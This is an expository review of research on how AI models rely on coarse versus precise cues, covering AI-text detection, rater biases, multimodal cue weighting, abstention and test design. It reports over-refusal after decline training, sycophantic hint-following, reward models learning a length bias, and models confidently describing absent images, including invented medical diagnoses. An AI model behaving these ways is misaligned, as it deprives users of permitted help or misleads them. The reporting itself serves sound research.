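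On the chat messages, most of the post-trained models had a negative matching index, such as −0.58 for Gemma 3 12B and −0.61 for Qwen3. They treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI. But the AI messages came from newer models told to sound like a private group chat, and the students used long words and adjectives more often. Laubrock suggests the models might have learned an outdated stereotype of formal AI prose, though the data can't confirm this. Qwen3's base model already had an index of −0.53, so post-training wasn't the only cause.

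Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." In every base model, probes perfectly decoded whether these statements were true, yet the Apertus base model's answers had a d′ of −0.88. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, its d′ rose to the maximum of 4.54. OLMo 2's d′ rose from 0.80 to 3.36.

The base models may have been using a coarse cue, whether the city and the country belong together. In both base models, a probe trained on statements without "not" ranked statements with "not" the wrong way round, as it would if it had picked up this cue. Laubrock didn't check, statement by statement, whether the models' answers followed the cue.

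### What a probe can and can't show

A successful probe doesn't show that the model could have used the information, because the probe learns from labelled examples that the model doesn't get when it answers. On the chat messages, a classifier that used only word frequencies reached a d′ of 1.73, above the median probe, so almost any internal record of the words would be enough for a probe to succeed.

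Adding 16 labelled examples to the prompt also raised d′ reliably in 8 of 11 tests on the chat messages. This suggests that the models had done poorly partly because they took the wrong properties as signs of AI. But the post-trained models still did worse than their base models in all five comparisons.

Better evidence comes from changing a model's internal states and seeing how its answers change. Laubrock copied states from the fine-tuned OLMo 2 into the base version while the base version judged negated statements. Copying only the states for the words of the statement, at layer 12 of 32, raised d′ from 0.34 to 2.59, compared with 3.09 for the fine-tuned model. The base model's later layers could evidently use the truth of a negated statement once it reached them in a suitable form. Fine-tuning had changed how the model encoded the statement as well as how it read out the answer.

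In Apertus, copying the states for the statement transferred at most 23% of the improvement. Copying the states at the positions after the statement, where the model prepares its answer, transferred most of it. The boundary between the two lenses is therefore less clear than the diagram suggests, and its location differs between models.

### Two thousand labels

OLMo 2's fine-tuning data contained 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but Laubrock found none to judge whether an AI had written a text. This suggested that post-training makes a model better at a judgment when the training data contain valid examples of that judgment.

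Laubrock tested the idea by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations. Some runs also included 1,994 judgments about whether German news texts were AI-written. The labels were correct, random or based on a stereotype that called the more formal texts AI-written regardless of their author. The table shows the d′ of the fine-tuned models' answers, averaged over three runs.

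| Test texts | No judgments added | Correct labels | Formality labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New examples of the same kind of news | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 |

Correct labels greatly improved accuracy on news and textbook summaries, including texts from AI models that had not written any of the training examples. On the chat messages, the same labels lowered accuracy to below chance.

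The reason is that the properties that distinguish AI news from human news are reversed in chats. Laubrock fitted a probe to news texts in the base model and applied it unchanged to the chats, where its d′ was −0.44. Classifiers based on word and character frequencies in the news reversed in the same way, so the reversal comes from the texts themselves. Across the 300 chat messages, the news probe's scores had a correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels. For the models trained on random labels, the correlation was 0.04.

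In the models trained on correct labels, a new probe could still separate AI chats from human ones, with a d′ of 1.32. So the models held information that would have helped with chats, but fine-tuning had taught them to answer from cues that were valid only for news. Every label was correct, so checking the labels for mistakes would not have revealed the problem.

The experiment shows that a small set of labels can determine which cues a model uses to answer. It doesn't explain the original fall in sensitivity, because the runs without added judgments didn't reproduce the effect of OLMo 2's official fine-tuning. It also used only one small base model.

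### Estimating weights from decisions

Policy capturing estimates how much weight a model gives each cue by regression on many of its decisions, as lens-model studies do with people. It doesn't require access to the model's internal state.

Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, applied this to 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial, described by 45 yes-or-no features. They compared the court's weights with those of ten language models by cosine similarity:

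cos θ = (β_court · β_model) / (‖β_court‖ ‖β_model‖)

A value of 1 means the weights have the same proportions, and a negative value means they tend to point in opposite directions. The models' values ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini.

Redundant cues can hide the wrong weights from cosine similarity as well as from the matching index, even though cosine similarity compares the weights themselves and the matching index compares predictions. Weller and Barkett used ridge regression, which tends to divide weight evenly between cues that always agree. If the court used one such cue and a model used the other, the regression would give the court and the model the same weights, and their similarity would be 1.

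When the researchers described the court's weights in the prompt, the similarity rose from −0.21 to about 0.70 for GPT-5.4-nano and from −0.06 to about 0.63 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Like the rule about track records, the description showed the models how to use facts they already had. Similarity correlated strongly with accuracy across models and prompts (0.85).

This worked much less well on historical German credit decisions. On a balanced set of 600 cases, the five models agreed with the bank's rating only 44% to 54% of the time, while a regression on the same cues agreed with it 71.5% of the time. DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68%, yet their accuracy differed by only about four percentage points.

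Weller and Barkett again described the organization's weights in the prompt. The models' average relative weight on the applicant's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35, and their weight on loan duration rose from 0.06 to 0.18. But four of the five models reduced their weight on whether the applicant was a foreign worker, even though the bank had used this cue. The results don't show whether the models resisted a discriminatory criterion or were bad at the task.

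A model's ratings of how much each cue matters to its decisions can also be misleading. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases, but the cue's relative weight, estimated from the model's decisions, was 0.15 at first and 0.03 after the researchers described the bank's policy. Those estimates leave out unlisted cues and interactions between cues.

### The cues that raters reward

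In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used policy capturing to study people who rate AI answers. Their data came from PRISM, a public collection from late 2023 in which 1,396 participants rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant scored each answer from 1 to 100. The researchers compared answers to the same prompt and controlled for which model wrote each one.

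Length had the largest weight. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher, while the same increase in relevance to the prompt added 3.69 points. Lists and headings added 1.93 points, and refusal language subtracted 2.14. If these effects are additive, an extra two thirds of a standard deviation in length roughly offsets a one standard deviation drop in relevance.

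Participants had said beforehand how much they cared about seven qualities, such as factual accuracy and safety. These priorities didn't reliably predict how much weight participants gave to the text features that the researchers had chosen to represent those qualities. But people who valued a quality more did give higher ratings to models that other participants saw as strong on it. The mismatch between priorities and weights may therefore come partly from poor text measures, not only from raters' lack of insight into their own judgments.

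Participants also tended to rate longer answers as more factual and informative. They may have used length as a coarse cue to these qualities, but Chen and colleagues did not independently check factual accuracy, so some longer answers may have deserved their higher scores. The answers were also short by current standards, with a median of 57 words.

A model can learn a coarse cue from ratings like these. Developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the assistant to score well with it. If raters favor longer answers, even on a scale with a label such as "helpful", the reward model can learn to score longer answers higher, and the assistant can then raise its score by writing more.

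Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, describe the same route for sycophancy, where raters prefer answers that agree with them. But their experiments show that a model can learn to follow a user's hint without this route. Most of the base models they tested already followed hints in plain text. In three assistants, eight attention heads accounted for 69% to 92% of the changes from a right answer to a hinted wrong one. Copying the base model's weights for such heads into an assistant barely changed how often it switched to the hinted wrong answer, so alignment training had probably not built the behaviour into those weights.

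The behaviour carried over to conversations after very little further training. The researchers fine-tuned a base Llama model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a hint. In chat format, the model then followed hints at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples.

The influence of hints also grew during the last stage of reinforcement learning in 12 of 13 comparisons. In the two model families tested, this stage rewards answers that a program can check, so raters' preference for agreement can't have directly caused the increase. Removing raters' biases from the training data would therefore address only one source of the problem.

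## What models fall back on when the precise cue is blurred or missing

When the precise cue is hard to read, it can be right to rely more on the coarse one, by an amount that depends on how noisy each cue is. Psychologists who study perception compare people with an ideal observer, a calculation that makes the best use of the available cues, and researchers now compare AI models with it too.

### The ideal observer

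Suppose two cues each give an unbiased estimate of the same quantity, with independent, normally distributed errors of variance σ₁² and σ₂². The most accurate combination weights each cue by the inverse of its variance:

w₁ = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²), w₂ = 1 − w₁

If the precise cue has a variance of 1 and the coarse cue a variance of 4, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined estimate has a variance of 0.8, lower than either cue alone. If blur raises the precise cue's variance to 16, the weights become 0.2 and 0.8 and the combined variance rises to 3.2. An observer who kept the old weights would get an estimate with a variance of 10.4, worse than using the coarse cue alone. Weight shifts gradually to the coarse cue as blur increases, whereas take-the-best switches from one cue to the next.

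Prior expectations act as another cue. When the evidence is noisy, an ideal observer's estimates move towards the average of what it has seen before. In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) tested nine models on estimates of length, position, distance and duration, and found this pattern when Llama-4 Maverick estimated the ratio between two line lengths. GPT-5 Mini was almost perfect with text but combined text and images inefficiently, so accuracy with one cue didn't guarantee good use of two.

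The formula also depends on the errors being independent. As *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026) points out, weighted averaging is only a special case of Bayesian cue combination. If the errors of the two cues above had a correlation of 0.5, the best weights before the blur would be 1 for the precise cue and 0 for the coarse one, which would add nothing. Two cues may agree because both are accurate or because they share the same errors, and averaging them helps much only in the first case.

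### When a conflict is too large to average

Averaging also assumes that both cues measure the same quantity. Suppose the precise cue reads 20 and the coarse cue 22, with variances of 1 and 4. The weighted average, 20.4, is sensible. If the coarse cue instead reads 30, the average is 22, but the 10-point gap between the cues is about 4.5 times the standard deviation expected from noise, so the coarse cue may have nothing to do with the quantity.

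Suppose the coarse cue is irrelevant in 5% of cases, and that in those cases the gap is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of 100 units. With a gap of 2, the odds are about 227 to 1 that both cues are relevant. With a gap of 10, they are about 65 to 1 that the coarse cue is irrelevant, so the best estimate is very close to 20. The two possibilities are equally likely at a gap of about 7.6. As the gap widens, the coarse cue should therefore pull the estimate further at first, and then less.

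People seem to do something similar. According to research reviewed in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), people weight their senses by reliability and discard one only when they infer that its signal comes from a separate source. But the size of a conflict doesn't show which cue is irrelevant, and the calculation above assumed that it was the coarse one.

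### Conflicting text and images

In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (October 2026) tested four small open models that accept both text and images. They used 2,765 questions, each with a passage and an image that supported different answers. For example, a passage might describe a grey sky while the image showed a blue one. They blurred the image and replaced words in the passage at random, each in six steps, which gave 36 combinations for every question.

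They measured how strongly a model preferred the passage's answer to the image's, in log-odds, and fitted this rule:

preference = prior + β_T × text evidence + β_V × image evidence

The prior is the model's preference when it sees only the question. The evidence from a source is how far that source, shown without the other source, moves this preference. Blurring an image weakens its evidence, so the image loses influence even though its weight, β_V, stays the same.

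The researchers fitted the rule's weights on cases with at most one degraded source, then used the rule to predict the models' preferences on new questions with both sources degraded. It explained 80% to 86% of the variance for three models and 69% for Gemma3. A rule that followed whichever source was more decisive on its own explained 45% to 61%. Letting the strength of one source change the weight of the other improved the fit by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the models showed little sign of discarding a source when the other strongly contradicted it.

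The weights also transferred to other kinds of damage. The researchers blacked out parts of the images and rewrote the passages to support their answers less strongly. The old weights explained at most 2.1 percentage points less of the variance in the new preferences than refitted weights did.

The table gives the range of each model's results across three question sets. A weight ratio above 1 means the model gives text more weight than images, and an evidence ratio above 1 means undamaged passages provided stronger evidence than undamaged images.

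| Model | Weight ratio, text to image | Evidence ratio, text to image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.06 to 1.45 | 1.36 to 2.66 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.96 to 1.27 | 1.41 to 3.77 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.56 to 0.68 | 1.44 to 2.88 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.56 to 0.65 | 1.86 to 3.07 |

A model can follow the text even when it gives images more weight. On photographs of real-world scenes, Qwen3.5-4B's text evidence was 2.88 times as strong as its image evidence. The model gave text only about 0.68 times the weight it gave images, which reduced the text's advantage to 1.94, but it still followed the text. On scanned documents, the two sources were nearly balanced, and a slight blur was enough to switch the model's preference from the image to the text.

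The researchers call the models biased observers because the best-fitting weights differ from 1, the weight that counts a source's evidence in full. They didn't treat either answer as correct, so their results can be used to predict a fallback but not to judge whether it was justified.

### A marker on a ruler

In September 2026, Xie and Alanwar compared six models more directly with an ideal observer. The models estimated the position of a marker on a ruled line. An image showed the marker as a blob with one of six levels of noise, and a sentence gave its position as a range with one of six widths. The two cues disagreed by 5% or 10% of the line's length.

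For each model, the researchers estimated how reliably it read the image without the sentence and calculated the weight an ideal observer would give the image. They then measured how much the model's actual weight changed with the ideal weight as reliability varied. A slope of 1 means the two changed by the same amount, and a slope of 0 means the model's weight didn't change. For the first column of results, they treated the sentence as a measurement with normally distributed error. For the second, they treated every position in the stated range as equally likely, which suits the task better.

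| Model | Slope, normal error | Slope, stated range |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.23 | 0.11 |

All six models shifted towards the more reliable cue, but by less than they should have. Depending on the model, 39% to 78% of individual answers were exactly the midpoint of the range in the sentence, rather than a blend of text and image. An average weight of 0.3 on the image often meant that a model copied the text most of the time and read the image otherwise. This is compatible with the smooth blending that Barua and colleagues found, because they measured probabilities, while a written answer gives only one value.

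When Xie and Alanwar removed the ruler from the image, the models' errors in reading the image rose sharply. The ideal weight on the image was then only 0.02 to 0.20, but five of the models nearly ignored it, giving it a weight of 0.00 to 0.07.

In another experiment, researchers recoloured objects in photographs, for example making a banana purple, and asked models for the colour. The models mostly reported the colour shown, but did so slightly less often when the question named the banana than when it said "the object". In five of the six models, this effect grew as the researchers drained colour from the image and the models fell back more on what they had learned about the object's usual colour. Naming the object reduced reports of the colour shown by 6% to 12% in relative terms on clean images, and by 10% to 36% once much of the colour was gone.

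### Unfamiliar input

Blur leaves some of the precise cue readable, but an input can also be unlike anything in training. In *How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?*, Bau and Andreas (2021) gave small language models sentence openings that ended in a very unlikely word. Older models that count word sequences are built to fall back on a shorter sequence, often just the last word, when they have no data on a longer one. Bau and Andreas tested whether neural models also relied on the last word, or ignored it and relied on the words before it.

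Both descriptions were partly right. A mixture fitted best, in which the probability of the next word was proportional to

p(word | rest of sentence)^λ₁ × p(word | last word)^λ₂

In English the two parts had roughly equal influence, while in Finnish and Chinese the rest of the sentence had more. The researchers chose the exponents that best fitted the test cases themselves, which makes the mixture look slightly better than it is. But taking logarithms turns this formula into a weighted sum, the form that Barua and colleagues later used to predict unseen cases in much larger models.

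In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found a different fallback. As inputs became less like the training data, a network's outputs moved towards a constant, usually close to the best guess it could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess reflects how common each class was in training. The pattern appeared on eight data sets of images and text, but not with adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network.

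The cause seems to lie in the network's later layers. Unfamiliar inputs produce internal signals that match the learned weights poorly, so the signals shrink from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the network's bias terms, which are the same for every input and together produce something close to the best constant guess.

Language models that write freely can fail in more ways. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, asked models to list 25 items when far fewer existed, such as the colours of the Olympic rings. Weaker models repeated themselves, while models with more parameters, more pretraining or instruction training repeated less and invented more. For questions about people who didn't exist, invented answers made up about 15% of the output from models with under a billion parameters and over 30% from larger ones. Within a single long answer, models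 shifted in the opposite direction, from correct facts to inventions, then to reworded versions of earlier items, and finally to exact repetition. Choosing words with some randomness reduced repetition but increased inventions, which are harder to spot.

### Images that were never there

Work from 2026 confirms that stronger models tend to invent missing content. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models such as GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 by asking about images without attaching any. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time, and most did so 90% to 100% of the time when the researchers added instructions typical of benchmark tests. Newer versions of a model sometimes did this more often than older ones. Larger models can be less prone to such errors, however. In one model family tested in *Teaching Vision-Language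 Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026), the 7-billion-parameter model answered as if a blank or wrong image were valid 45% of the time, compared with 28% for the 72-billion-parameter model.

These answers are specific to the question, so they don't look like a return to a constant. When Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose medical images that didn't exist, it named diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, more often than it reported a normal result or declined. This may fit with the earlier finding because only the image was missing. The model could still read the question and base its best guess on that, rather than guessing with no input at all.

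Xie and Alanwar tested two robot controllers in simulation. When the same scene allowed ten different tasks and the instruction was unreadable, each controller carried out a single default task, such as turning on the stove. When the arrangement of objects had always indicated the task, one controller still succeeded at least 97% of the time with a gibberish instruction, because it went by the arrangement. The other succeeded 62% to 72% of the time.

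Ahmed and colleagues explain the invented images by looking at what training rewards. Write A for the answer, V for the image and Q for the question. Ignoring the image raises the lowest achievable training loss by

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

A model that ignores the image loses only the information that the image adds once the question is known, which is little if the question usually gives the answer away. In the refund shop, a model that reads the tone but ignores the delivery record loses only 0.14 bits per request. Training data also rarely contain questions with missing images, so the training loss barely depends on how the model handles them. The researchers suggest that the model responds as if it had filled in the most likely image for the question. This would explain the alarming diagnoses, since people tend to collect medical images that show something wrong.

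Experiments suggest that training data affects how a model responds when the image is blank or wrong. After fine-tuning only on questions with the correct image, a model answered as if the image were valid in 96% of such cases, up from 45%.

### The case for keeping the coarse cue

Training models to ignore coarse cues altogether can make them perform worse when the precise cue is blurred or missing. In *Adaptive Contextual Perception*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2023) trained 340 image classifiers on objects pasted onto backgrounds that usually matched them. One test put clear objects on unrelated backgrounds, and the other put blurred or otherwise damaged objects on matching backgrounds. Classifiers that did better on one test tended to do worse on the other, with correlations of −0.94 and −0.88 in the two data sets.

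With plain coloured backgrounds, ordinary training gave 29% accuracy on the first test and 95% on the second. Most methods designed to remove reliance on backgrounds improved the first score and lowered the second. The researchers argue for giving the background a small but nonzero weight, so that the model can use it when the object is unclear. They trained classifiers on objects with random backgrounds and on backgrounds alone, which raised the first score to 43% and lowered the second only to 92%. With photographs of scenes as backgrounds, both scores improved by about two points.

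In the second test, the background always matched the damaged object, so the design favoured relying on the background. If unclear objects tended to appear in unusual places, relying on the background would cause more errors.

### When a fallback is sound

Suppose the precise cue is missing in a share m of cases. The accuracy of falling back on the coarse cue is its validity in those cases, v_m, which may differ from its overall validity, v. Even if all the coarse cue's errors fell where the precise cue was missing, the errors could not exceed 1 − v of all cases, so

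v_m ≥ 1 − (1 − v)/m

In the shop, the tone's overall validity, v, is 98%. The rarer the missing records are, the less this guarantees about the tone's accuracy on them. If half the records are missing, the tone must be right for at least 96% of those. If 10% are missing, the minimum falls to 80%, and if 2% are missing, the tone could be wrong for all of them.

If the courier's system fails at random, the requests with missing records are like all the others, so the tone is still right 98% of the time. But a dishonest customer might send an angry message with a false order number so that the shop finds no record. The tone would then be wrong in the cases where the assistant depends on it.

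The coarse cue also has to be more accurate than the best constant answer. Lost parcels may be more likely than delivered ones to have no record. If 95% of customers with a missing record are owed a refund, always paying is right 95% of the time, so following the tone helps only if it is right more often.

A correct answer can still mislead people who assume it came from the precise cue. Asadi and colleagues found that leading models kept 70% to 80% of their scores on image benchmarks when given no images. A doctor who wants a second opinion on a scan gains little from an answer based on the wording of the question, even if it is correct, and may wrongly take it as confirmation.

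### Falling back, abstaining or asking

A model could also decline to decide, or ask for the missing information. The best choice depends on the costs. Suppose a wrong refund decision costs the shop $50, and passing a request to staff costs $5 and always leads to the correct decision. Asking the courier costs $1 and recovers the record 90% of the time. If the courier can't help, the assistant either decides without the record or passes the request to staff, whichever is cheaper on average. The table shows the average cost per request.

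| Tone's validity when the record is missing | Follow the tone | Pass to staff | Ask the courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | $1.00 | $5.00 | $1.10 |
| 95% | $2.50 | $5.00 | $1.25 |
| 80% | $10.00 | $5.00 | $1.50 |

Passing the request to staff has a lower expected loss than following the tone when the tone is less than 90% valid, and asking has a lower expected loss than following it when the tone is less than about 97.8% valid.

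Kang and colleagues built such penalties into training. Their networks learned to predict the reward for each possible answer and for abstaining. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one −4 and abstaining 0, so answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was at least 80%. On unfamiliar inputs, the predicted rewards move towards their averages. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one class is −3.5, so the network abstains, even though it was never trained on unfamiliar inputs.

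Language models have been much less cautious. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that had no definite answer, such as how much medicine to give a dog whose weight the user hadn't stated. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it. Some expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem can be solved, but often don't act on that information.

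The models in those two studies are now old, and a well-written instruction did make them abstain more often. There is less evidence on whether models ask for what is missing, because Kirichenko and colleagues count a request for clarification as an abstention. Asadi and colleagues argue that a model should ask for a missing image, but they tested only whether it described one anyway. When they told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell in most categories. They suggest that it became more conservative and stopped using some of the hidden patterns in the questions.

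Training can teach models to decline to answer when an image is blank or wrong. Ahmed and colleagues paired each training question with its correct image, a blank image and two kinds of wrong image, and taught the model to decline for all but the correct one. Across ten base models, the share of blank or wrong images that the models treated as valid fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The automated judge tended to overcount these cases, so the true rates are probably lower.

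The training examples had to match the kind of failure. Training with blank images alone eliminated the problem for blank images, but models still answered 92% of questions paired with a wrong image. Training models more generally to refuse unanswerable questions did little for either case. Wrong images of the right type, such as another patient's X-ray, were the hardest to catch. Averaged over four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the full method reduced the error rate from 74% to 0.4% for blank images, but only from 38% to 24% for wrong images of the right type.

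The trained models also refused more questions they could have answered. In the same four runs, refusals on correct images rose from 3% to 15% on average, and ranged from 4% to 25% across runs that differed only in their random seed.

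## How an evaluation can reveal reliance on the coarse cue

Ordinary data rarely contain cases in which the cues disagree or the precise one is missing, so a tester has to find or build them. The research on people and on networks suggests a procedure with six steps:

1. List the cues that could lead to the right answer.
2. Measure each cue's validity in the training data and how often the cues agree.
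3. Cross the precise cue with each coarse cue, so that every combination occurs equally often.
4. Add cases in which the precise cue is missing or blurred.
5. Estimate the cue weights from the model's answers.
6. Predict the model's accuracy under a stated shift.

### Listing and crossing the cues

For the refund assistant, the list would include the delivery record, the customer's tone, the courier, the order value, the request channel and the length of the message. The shop already has the figures for the second step for two of these cues. The delivery record has a validity of 100%, the tone has a validity of 98%, and the two agree in 98% of cases. A cue that doesn't predict refunds in the training data is less urgent to test, though a pretrained model may already favour it.

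Crossing all the cues with one another soon becomes impractical, since ten two-valued cues have 1,024 combinations. Crossing the record with each of the other nine separately takes only 36 cells. The tester can start with the cues that a small network learns from the fewest examples, or with those that rank high in feature-strength ratings.

The tester takes real requests and rewrites each message in the other tone without changing the facts, so that each record appears with both tones. The table shows how often each of the four rules from the invented example would grant a refund. For these figures, half the requests come through each channel, the record-only and switching rules treat a blank as "delivered", and "left with neighbour" is a weak sign of delivery.

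| Rule | No parcel, angry | No parcel, calm | Delivered, angry | Delivered, calm | Blank record, angry | "Left with neighbour", angry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tone only | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Weighted sum (record 3, tone 1) | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Switch by channel | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

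The weighted sum and the record-only rule differ only on blank and ambiguous records. A rate of 50% within a cell means that something other than record and tone affects the answer. Here, splitting the cell by channel would reveal the switch.

If the model reports probabilities, the tester can estimate the weights directly. The weighted sum is 4, 2, −2 and −4 in the four crossed cells. Changing the record moves the sum by 6 and changing the tone moves it by 2, which recovers the 3 to 1 ratio of their weights. With many cues, the tester can use regression, as in policy capturing. Crossing the cues also helps with regression, because their redundancy in ordinary requests would make the variance of each estimated weight about 13 times as large.

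### Picking the cases that separate the candidates

A tester with a short list of possible rules may need only two cases, such as an angry phone request with a "delivered" record and an angry website request with a blank record. The record-only rule refuses both, the tone-only rule grants both, the weighted sum grants only the website request, and the switching rule grants only the phone request. The two answers therefore identify the rule if the assistant follows one of these four exactly. A real model also makes other errors, so the tester would repeat each case with different requests.

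*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an algorithm. The algorithm runs a test for which the remaining candidates predict different results, discards those that predicted the wrong one, and repeats until no allowed test can separate the candidates that are left. The paper also proves that more data of the original kind can't replace such tests. If two models fit all the data but differ on some edited inputs, then in the worst case any method that learns only from those data has an expected error rate on edits of at least half the rate at which the two models differ.

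The researchers demonstrated the problem with images of coloured digits, in which ink colour worked as well as shape for getting the right answer. Networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on held-out images. When the researchers edited single digits, the networks' answers disagreed with the shapes 26% of the time, as often as labels based on colour did. The algorithm needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to establish what a network was using.

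Its guarantee holds only if the true rule is among the candidates. Some networks bypassed an internal unit that every candidate rule relied on, so guarantees about that unit could be wrong without warning. Twenty extra random edits exposed 69% of these false guarantees, so a tester should include some random cases even when a handful of chosen ones seem to be enough.

### How many conflict cases to test

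Suppose the shop tests its assistant on 1,000 random requests, of which about 20 are conflict cases, and the assistant gets all 20 right. If it fails on a share p of conflict cases, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that would still produce such a clean result 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 20, the tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is no higher than 13.9%. A failure rate that high would cause errors in 0.3% of requests in the training mix, but in 5.6% if the cues agreed on only 60% of requests.

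| Conflict cases, all correct | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Random requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 1,000 |
| 59 | 5% | about 3,000 |
| 299 | 1% | about 15,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | about 150,000 |

If the assistant fails once, the tester needs 473 conflict cases instead of 299 to establish the 1% bound. The tester should also treat calm customers without a parcel and angry customers with one as separate groups, because the assistant may handle one group much better than the other. Getting 299 cases from each group would take about 30,000 random requests, or 598 constructed ones.

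The formula assumes independent cases. If the tester makes 299 versions of one message, the result mostly concerns that message. The developer also should not use the same cases to choose between models. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), most of the data sets had only two examples in each minority group. Validation scores based on these examples consistently overestimated test performance and sometimes led to the wrong choice of training settings. An extensive search can find a model that gets two examples right by luck.

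### Predicting accuracy under a stated shift

If a shift changes only how common each combination of cues is, the tester can calculate the new accuracy:

accuracy after the shift = sum over all cells of (cell's new share × accuracy measured in that cell)

Suppose the crossed test finds that the assistant is right in 99% of cases where record and tone agree, 95% of cases where an angry customer received the parcel, and 80% of cases where a calm customer didn't. Its accuracy on the training mix is 98.8%. If 40% of the customers who received their parcels write angrily, accuracy falls only to 98.0%. If 40% of the customers who didn't receive their parcels write calmly, it falls to 95.2%. Both shifts raise the share of requests where record and tone conflict to 21%, so a prediction that used one average accuracy for all such requests would be wrong for both shifts.

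Blank records add two more cells, one for each tone. For these, the tester also needs to know how often a refund is due with each tone when the record is blank, since this may differ from the usual rate.

The calculation fails if requests within a cell change too, for instance if the newly angry customers also write in another language. Algorithms that estimate a model's performance on new data don't solve this problem. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared such algorithms, and they failed when the data contained subgroups defined by strong spurious correlations, which is when the shop would need them. On data with subgroups formed without such correlations, the estimates of five algorithms tracked actual performance fairly well, with average rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.79.

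After any attempt to repair the model, the tester should rerun every cell, including those where the cues agree. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two image-and-text models on examples with misleading cues. As these examples made up more of the training set, accuracy rose on new kinds of misleading cue but fell on examples without misleading cues.

### Equal scores, different cues

A test result describes one trained model and may not apply to another model from the same training procedure. D'Amour and colleagues showed this in their 2020 paper on underspecification. They trained five copies of the language model BERT and fine-tuned each 20 times, changing only the random seed. All the models scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on a task of rating how similar two sentences are. They then measured how strongly each model associated professions with women or men. The correlation between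 these associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models.

Redundant cues produced a similar result in genetics. Many groups of genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a risk score can use any one variant from a group. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores using different variants from each group. All did about equally well on British patients, but a score's performance on them was hardly related to its performance on other patients (rank correlation 0.135).

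In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) found the same problem in newer models. They fine-tuned a speech recognition model six times from identical weights, each time with a different random seed, so the seed could affect little besides the order of the training examples and which connections were randomly switched off during training. The six versions' word error rates differed by 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings like those in training, but by 8.57 points on another collection of speech. The version that made the fewest errors on the held-out recordings made the most on the other collection. With a model four times as large and three seeds, the differences were 0.06 and 2.66 points.

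Ginjala and colleagues didn't test which cues the versions used, so their study shows that the versions behaved differently but not that they relied on different cues. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes the two, using "decision-basis multiplicity" for models that score almost equally well while relying on different inputs. Safety behaviour can also vary with the seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model fine-tuned with the same data and settings had harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82.

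More varied training data seem to reduce the variation between seeds. In Ginjala and colleagues' original experiment, the seed affected differences between groups of speakers more than the audio compression setting did in 23 of 30 comparisons. When they roughly doubled the training set and added more difficult recordings, that number fell to 6. Training for three passes over the original data instead of one increased the variation between seeds.

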